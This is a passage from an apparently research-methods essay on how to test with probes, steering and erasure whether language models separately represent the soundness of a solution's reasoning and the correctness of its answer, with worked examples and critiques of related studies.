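The hit rate is the share of sound solutions the model calls sound, and the false-alarm rate is the share of flawed solutions it calls sound. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve. If the model calls 84% of sound solutions and 16% of flawed ones sound, d′ is about 1 − (−1) = 2.

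Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the model's confidence ratings. Dividing it by the model's actual d′ gives the M-ratio, which measures how much of the available evidence the confidence ratings reflect. Suppose the more accurate model has a d′ of 2 but a meta-d′ of 1, meaning that its confidence separates right from wrong verdicts only as well as that of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1. Its M-ratio is 0.5. The less accurate model has a d′ of 1, so the same meta-d′ would give it an M-ratio of 1.

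Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three tasks, including deciding whether a sentence came from speech or writing and whether it was positive or negative. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. AUROC closely followed d′ across models and tasks, and sometimes gave the opposite ranking to the M-ratio. For example, Mistral had a higher M-ratio but a lower AUROC on the speech-or-writing task than DeepSeek had on the positive-or-negative task.

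The M-ratio suits process judgments because "sound or flawed" is a choice between two options. Researchers could calculate one M-ratio for verdicts on the steps and another for verdicts on the answer. A large difference would suggest that the model evaluates one kind of verdict better than the other, though it wouldn't by itself show that the two verdicts rely on separate signals.

On multiple-choice questions, lucky guesses distort measures of how accurate students' confidence is. A student who guesses, reports low confidence and happens to be right seems to have judged badly, although the low confidence was reasonable. Weaker students guess more, so their confidence looks less accurate than it is. Vuorre and Metcalfe (2021), in *Measures of relative metacognitive accuracy are confounded with task performance*, found that students who did better at maths also seemed to have more accurate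 confidence on multiple-choice tests, but not when they had to write their own answers.

Cacioli (2026) explains in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* that meta-d′ doesn't suit open-ended questions either. Because the model doesn't choose between two options, researchers would have to calculate d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence and correctness, which forces their ratio close to 1. Cacioli instead calculated the share of uncertainty about whether an answer is right that the model's confidence removes. On trivia questions, this share ranged from 0.15 to 0.30 across four small models.

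An earlier version of Cacioli's study ranked Mistral's confidence as the most informative of the four, but the automatic scorer had often marked right answers wrong when they appeared inside longer sentences. It missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. Mistral fell to third after Cacioli corrected the scoring. Errors in labelling solutions as sound or flawed could change a comparison of process judgments just as easily, so people should check a sample of the labels for every model and every combination.

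## Probing and intervention experiments that could separate the two signals

Behavioural tests show whether a model can rate a solution's steps and answer separately when asked, but not whether its activations already distinguish the two when it finishes reading the solution. The model could work out each rating only after it sees the question asking for it. To find out, researchers can train one probe to detect sound reasoning and another to detect right answers, check what each probe responds to, and intervene on the activations to see which ratings change.

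### Training the two probes

The experiment needs solutions in all four combinations of sound or flawed reasoning with a right or wrong answer. Let SR be the model's average activation for sound solutions with right answers, FW the average for flawed solutions with wrong answers, and so on. Then

soundness direction = ½ × [(SR − FR) + (SW − FW)]

correctness direction = ½ × [(SR − SW) + (FR − FW)]

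The two directions add up to SR − FW, the difference between the two most common combinations in ordinary schoolwork. A probe trained on schoolwork therefore mixes the two signals. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to separate an answer's correctness from the model's own verdict on it.

Matching the training solutions prevents this mixing. The full procedure has six steps:

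1. Record activations at the last token of each solution, before the model sees any question about it.
2. Train the soundness probe on sound and flawed solutions that all have right answers.
3. Train the correctness probe on right and wrong answers that all follow from sound reasoning.
4. Test both probes on new solutions, including the contrast that the other probe was trained on.
5. Test them on kinds of flaw and subjects that were not in the training set.
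6. Test them on reasoning the model wrote itself.

If the signals are separate, the AUROCs in step 4 should look like this:

| Solutions to tell apart | Soundness probe | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and flawed, all with right answers | High | 0.5 |
| Sound and flawed, all with wrong answers | High | 0.5 |
| Right and wrong answers, all with sound reasoning | 0.5 | High |
| Right and wrong answers, all with flawed reasoning | 0.5 | High |

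If there is only one signal, both probes should score well above 0.5 in every row.

The second row would also expose a probe that relies on a shortcut. In the spider problems, a solver has to use a leaflet's figure for the number of legs. Among solutions that answer 56, the leaflet gives eight legs for the sound ones and six for the flawed ones, so a probe could separate them perfectly by detecting the number in the leaflet. Among solutions that answer 42, the pairing is reversed, so this probe would rank every flawed solution above every sound one, an AUROC of 0.

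Training on both answers at once removes the shortcut, but the probe may then learn to cancel out the answer's influence, so researchers should train both versions. If only the version trained on both answers passes, the activations contain enough information to separate soundness from correctness, but the most obvious difference between sound and flawed solutions still depends on the answer.

### New flaws, new subjects and the model's own reasoning

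A probe trained on solutions with deleted steps may have learned to detect missing steps rather than unsound reasoning. To check, researchers can train a probe on every kind of flaw except one, test it on the kind left out, and repeat for each kind.

In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) tested whether correctness probes transfer between languages, and their design is a good template for tests on new subjects. They trained a probe on a model's answers to questions in French, tested it in five other languages, and trained a probe in each of those languages for comparison. The table shows the AUROCs on one set of questions for probes using Qwen3 8B's activations at the end of the answer.

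| Test language | Probe trained in French | Probe trained in the test language |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Russian | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Polish | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| English | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Japanese | 0.64 | 0.87 |

The Japanese-trained probe shows that the model's activations contain information about whether its Japanese answers are right, but the French-trained probe can't detect it well. Without the comparison, the Japanese result might suggest that the activations contain little of this information. The model's log-probabilities also did better than the French-trained probe in Japanese, with an AUROC of 0.81.

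Ranking and calibration transferred differently between languages. On another set of questions, the French-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.72 in Russian, only 0.08 below the Russian-trained probe, but its expected calibration error was 0.42 instead of 0.14. Kyriakou and colleagues found that ranking generally got worse as languages became less similar to French, while calibration depended more on how much the model's accuracy differed between the two languages.

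A soundness probe trained on maths could be tested on chemistry and law, alongside probes trained on each of those subjects. Researchers could also translate the solutions, which changes the words but not the logic. If a probe trained on French solutions still works on Japanese translations, it can't have relied on particular French phrases.

Applying probes to a model's own reasoning is harder. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) offers some encouraging evidence. Its probes, trained on bare sums, detected arithmetic errors in written solutions to word problems with up to 85% accuracy. *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (2025) reports that probes for behaviours visible in the text transferred well between kinds of training data, but that probes for deception and similar behaviours often didn't. Unsound steps are usually visible in the text,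 so probes for them may transfer well too.

Models process their own text differently from other text. According to *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), the entropy of their next-token probabilities is three to four times lower on text they wrote. Models' own mistakes may also differ from those that researchers insert. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) tests the two kinds of error separately for this reason.

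Advani found flawed reasoning behind at least half of small models' right answers, so these models provide many natural test cases. Researchers could sample many attempts at each problem and compare sound and flawed attempts that reach the same answer. To produce sound reasoning with a wrong answer, they could have the model reason from a leaflet containing false information. People would need to check the labels, though Subhnil and colleagues point out that even people can disagree about which step is wrong.

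### Other signals a probe could detect

Matching for the answer leaves at least five other explanations for a successful soundness probe.

A probe that separates sound solutions from flawed ones may be detecting traces of the editing, such as a shorter solution where a step is missing. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model was trained on a benchmark's questions, compares its probes with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences. A soundness probe should also outperform such a classifier. The classifier should use only features such as length, vocabulary and the order of numbers, because one that could follow the argument would be detecting soundness itself. Researchers should also edit the sound solutions as heavily as the flawed ones, for example by deleting a redundant line or swapping two independent steps.

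Problem difficulty is easier to rule out, because researchers can compare a sound and a flawed solution to the same problem.

A probe may also detect the verdict the model is about to give. Lu tested this with correctness probes on four models of up to 14 billion parameters. For each maths or film question, Lu took one right and one wrong answer from the same model, asked the model whether each was correct, and kept only confident verdicts. Suppose the model answers that 14 × 14 is 197 and then confidently endorses this answer. A probe that tracks correctness should score it lower than a right answer that the model rejects, while a probe that tracks the verdict should score it higher.

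Lu built a direction from the difference between right and wrong answers, without using the model's verdicts. In all eight tests on the subject it wasn't built from, the direction ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. Lu took the activations from before the request for a verdict, so the direction picked up something that predicted the verdict rather than the truth. Sun and colleagues' validity probe could have the same problem, because they trained it only on solutions that the model had judged correctly.

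Researchers can test a soundness probe on cases where the true label and the model's verdict on the steps disagree. A probe that follows the verdict may still be working, since the aim is to find the model's own assessment of the reasoning, which can be wrong. But the signal should be specific to the steps. If it predicts the model's verdict on the answer just as well, it is probably a general signal of approval.

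Text likelihood is another possible confound, because a model usually assigns a lower probability to a flawed step than to a sound one. Lu removed the influence of average log-probability and length from the probe scores, and the verdict still explained them better than correctness did. With soundness probes, this correction could remove part of the signal being tested, since low probability may be part of how a model detects a flaw. A fairer control is to add sound solutions with odd wording and flawed ones with predictable wording. A soundness probe should still separate the sound solutions from the flawed ones.

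Finally, the probe may detect readiness to stand by the solution, which Kumaran could predict from Gemma 4's activations just after the answer. To test this, researchers can vary the penalty for a bad solution, as in the behavioural experiments, but here the prompt has to state the penalty before the solution so that it can affect the activations the probe reads. If the probe's output falls as the penalty rises, the probe is partly measuring readiness to stand by the solution.

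### Random labels and unused information

A linear probe has one weight for every number in the activation, plus a bias term. With 4,096 numbers, it can usually fit any labels, even random ones, on up to 4,097 solutions. Testing on new solutions exposes most of this memorisation, unless they resemble the training solutions, for instance because they answer variants of the same problems.

Hewitt and Liang devised a control task in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) to check whether a probe's accuracy could come from memorisation. They studied probes for parts of speech and gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe could learn these labels only by memorising words. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

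Researchers could train a control probe on random labels, giving each problem one label that all variants of its solution share. If the soundness probe has an AUROC of 0.85 and the control probe 0.80, the selectivity (the difference between them) is only 0.05, and recognising problems might explain most of the soundness probe's result. If the control probe scores 0.55, that explanation is much less likely.

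The random labels have to preserve any shortcut the researchers want to rule out. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which activations from a reasoning trace would lead to success. Success rates varied with position in the trace, so a probe could have done well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other. A soundness probe for written reasoning needs the same control, since errors may be more common late in a trace.

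Control tasks, which use random labels, have two limits. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on these labels fell substantially when the probes used an untrained model's activations, so this accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe. Control tasks also can't rule out that a probe detects traces of editing instead of soundness. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to both, so a probe that detects deleted lines would pass. Sun and colleagues' test with random labels therefore can't establish their conclusion that the probe had isolated genuine reasoning features.

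Even a selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the information, since one layer may compute something that no later layer uses. A failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent, because it shows only that a linear classifier couldn't extract it at that layer and token.

### The causal test

Researchers can test whether the model uses each signal by steering along each direction and measuring both ratings, which gives four effects per model. The table below shows invented results for three imaginary models, as changes in percentage points.

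| Direction steered | Separate: process | Separate: result | Shared: process | Shared: result | Partly shared: process | Partly shared: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | +20 | +1 | +20 | +15 | +20 | +10 |
| Correctness | +1 | +18 | +24 | +18 | +12 | +18 |

Steering along each direction changes almost only its own rating if the model has separate signals, but changes both ratings in the same proportion if it has one shared signal. Here, steering along either direction changes process judgments and result confidence in a ratio of 4 to 3, which is consistent with a shared signal.

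The ratio has to be the same because each direction can act only through the one signal. Suppose steering along the soundness direction raises that signal by m and steering along the correctness direction raises it by n, and the process judgment rises by p points and result confidence by r points for each unit of the signal. The four effects are then mp, mr, np and nr. Multiplying the two cross-effects gives the same result as multiplying the two effects on each direction's own rating, so

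overlap = (mr × np) / (mp × nr) = 1

In the table, the overlap is 1 for the shared signal, 0.33 for the partly shared signals and 0.003 for the separate ones. The calculation assumes that ratings change roughly in proportion to steering strength, so researchers should test several steering strengths on solutions with middling ratings.

An overlap between 0 and 1 is harder to interpret. The two signals may share a component, or they may be separate, with each probe direction picking up a little of the other signal. The model could also be reasonably inferring from good steps that the answer is right, unless it already knows the answer and can check the steps.

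Steering could also make the model favour high numbers regardless of soundness. Researchers can test this by reversing the scale so that 0 means "certainly sound". Steering would still raise the number if it only favours high ones, but a direction that represents soundness should lower it.

Such measurements could follow the method of Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They steered three models along directions for about 50 behaviours, such as thoroughness, and had another model score each response on 67 behaviours from 1 to 4. They tested each direction at five strengths and calculated how steeply each score changed. Random directions changed scores by about 0.007 points, while the typical significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25. Between a third and a half of all pairs of behaviours showed a significant side effect, so steering along the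 soundness direction might well affect result confidence even if the two signals were mostly separate.

### Erasing a signal

Researchers can also remove a direction instead of adding one. Suppose the model can no longer distinguish sound steps from flawed ones after the soundness direction is removed, but can still distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If removing the correctness direction has the opposite effect, the model depends on different information for each judgment.

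*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) demonstrates that removing only the probe's direction is not enough to remove the information. Suppose the activations contain the same value twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Erasing that copy leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second. The model's performance collapses if it used the first copy, even though the information is still there. If it used the second, its performance doesn't change, and researchers may wrongly conclude that it never needed the information.

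Jiang found this in small models trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. In one model, a new probe was 100% accurate both before and after the removal. Jiang therefore removes a direction, trains a new probe, removes that probe's direction too, and repeats until no linear probe does better than chance. Removing many directions damages a model whatever they represent, so Jiang compares the result with removing an equal number of random ones. In two pretrained models, full erasure reduced relative accuracy on the task by 71% and 89%, while removing random directions reduced it by less than 3%. The method can't remove information that only a nonlinear probe could find.

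Erasing one signal must also leave the other intact. After erasing soundness, researchers should check that a new correctness probe still works. If it doesn't, they can't tell whether the model uses one signal for both judgments or the erasure removed two separate signals that overlap.

### Why cosine similarity is not enough

These interventions are needed even when the cosine similarity between the two directions is known, because the effect of steering also depends on how later layers process the activations. Bertolazzi and colleagues compared the validity and plausibility directions by cosine similarity before steering across tasks.

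The soundness and correctness directions can have a cosine similarity of 0 and still affect the model's ratings in the same way. Suppose the activations have only two dimensions, the soundness direction is (1, 0), and the correctness direction is (0, 1). If later layers compute both the soundness rating and the correctness rating by adding the two coordinates, moving the activations equally far along either direction raises both ratings by the same amount.

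Two directions can overlap even when steering along each one leaves the other judgment unchanged. Suppose the correctness direction is (0.6, 0.8), which has a similarity of 0.6 to the soundness direction. If the process judgment is 0.8 times the first number minus 0.6 times the second, steering towards correctness changes it by 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. If result confidence depends only on the second number, steering towards soundness doesn't change it.

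In real models, cosine similarity predicts side effects poorly. In Ong and colleagues' experiment, it explained at most 19% of the variation, and the best of five alternative measures reached only 23%. Similarity is also the same in both directions, but side effects often differ. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

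Chance alone could also produce a similarity near 0, because the similarity between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions has a standard deviation of about 0.016.

### Keeping activations within their normal range

Steering experiments may produce evidence about states that the model never enters by itself. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that any prompt could produce. But the number of prompts of a given length is finite, so even a tiny nudge would almost always miss all the activations they produce. The proof is therefore a weaker objection to steering than it seems, and how far the activation moves matters more.

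According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), weak steering may change nothing, while strong steering may give later layers activations unlike those in training and so produce incoherent text. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that this damage grows steadily with steering strength. If strong steering lowers both ratings, the cause could be general damage rather than a shared signal.

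Ong and colleagues limited the strength of each direction to the range in which the text remained coherent. That check is less useful for ratings, because a damaged model can still write a plausible percentage. Researchers can instead measure how far apart sound and flawed solutions lie along a direction and limit the intervention to that distance. They can also ask the model unrelated questions, such as which of two numbers is larger, to check that it still works normally. Another option is activation patching from a matched solution, which inserts values that the model did produce, although in a different context.

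### Six "metacognitive" states

Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) note in *Metacognition in LLMs* that researchers have no agreed definition of metacognition in language models and use the word for anything from revising an output to assessing competence. A study with "metacognition" in its title may therefore not be about judgments of reasoning.

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, combined probing and steering to study six states. They created each state by putting one of two opposite instructions before the same question.

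| State | One version of the prompt | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness | The answer will be scored | A friend is asking casually |
| Self-assessed capability | The model is a mathematical expert | The model is small and often makes mistakes |
| Perceived risk | Errors have consequences | It is only practice |
| Computational effort | Answer immediately | Take time and show all reasoning |
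| Audience expertise | Explain to a PhD researcher | Explain to a five-year-old |
| Intentionality | Give only a precise, factual answer | Explore the topic creatively |

None of these is a process judgment, because the probes read the last token of the prompt, before the model had done any reasoning to assess. Self-assessed capability comes closest, but it reflects how the prompt describes the model's general ability, not how well a particular solution went.

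The probes' average accuracy rose from 63% in a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 85% at 14 billion and nearly 100% at 30 billion. At 30 billion, a probe identified the effort instruction perfectly from the first layer, which suggests it was detecting the instruction's words.

To test whether the probes transfer, Li and colleagues applied them to a new set of factual questions. Average accuracy was 68%, 94%, 80% and 75% in four Qwen models of increasing size, and 54% in Llama-4-Scout. They interpret these results as evidence of general internal states. But they put the same instructions before the new questions, so a probe that detected phrases such as "Your answer will be scored" would also have transferred. Rewording the instructions would make the test better. The individual results for Llama-4-Scout and the largest Qwen model are all multiples of 25%, so each may be based on as few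 as four prompts.

Li and colleagues then steered the models and scored features of their responses, such as length, hedging and technical vocabulary. In the 30-billion-parameter model, steering towards an immediate answer shortened responses by 28%. In the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 25% with steering towards low capability and 44% with steering towards high capability. Both tests used only 16 questions, so the second result is a difference between four and seven right answers, and the model got six right without steering. In the larger model, steering towards high capability slightly lowered accuracy.

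They describe audience expertise as readable but having no effect on behaviour, which would make it a good example of unused information. This holds for some of the models, but in the largest one, steering changed the expertise score by half a point, opposite to the expected direction.

The six probe directions were nearly at right angles, with similarities of at most 0.25, and Li and colleagues infer that the states are independent. But the measured similarity depends on the method. When the researchers compared averages of the same activations instead of probe weights, a single component explained 68% to 97% of the variation across the six states. They attribute this component to a common signal that the prompt had been modified.

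They also steered along all six directions at once, expecting every score to rise. Across the five models, 16 of the 30 scores rose, about the 15 expected if rises and falls were equally likely. When they steered along one direction, they reported the effect on the score for that state but not on the other five scores. Testing whether the signals are separate requires those missing results.

### Results that would count against separate signals

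A single failed test would not show that a model has only one signal. The case would be strong if the following results held together, after controls for the other explanations:

- Each probe works on the contrast it was trained on and also on the other's. The soundness probe ranks right answers above wrong ones when the reasoning is equally sound, and the correctness probe ranks sound reasoning above flawed when the answers are equally right.
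- Steering along either direction changes process judgments and result confidence in the same proportion, at several strengths and layers.
- Erasing either signal removes the model's ability to judge both the steps and the answer, while removing the same number of random directions does little harm.
- The pattern also appears in the model's own reasoning, because a model could have separate signals for a stranger's solution but only one for its own.

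If no probe could detect soundness once answers were matched, the model might have no signal for it, or might represent it in a form that linear probes miss. Asking the model to rate reasoning and answers separately could help to decide between these. If it still rated sound solutions with wrong answers higher for reasoning, and flawed solutions with right answers higher for their answers, it must have some information about soundness. If its activations showed only one signal at the end of a solution, the most likely explanation would be that it checks the steps only when asked about them.
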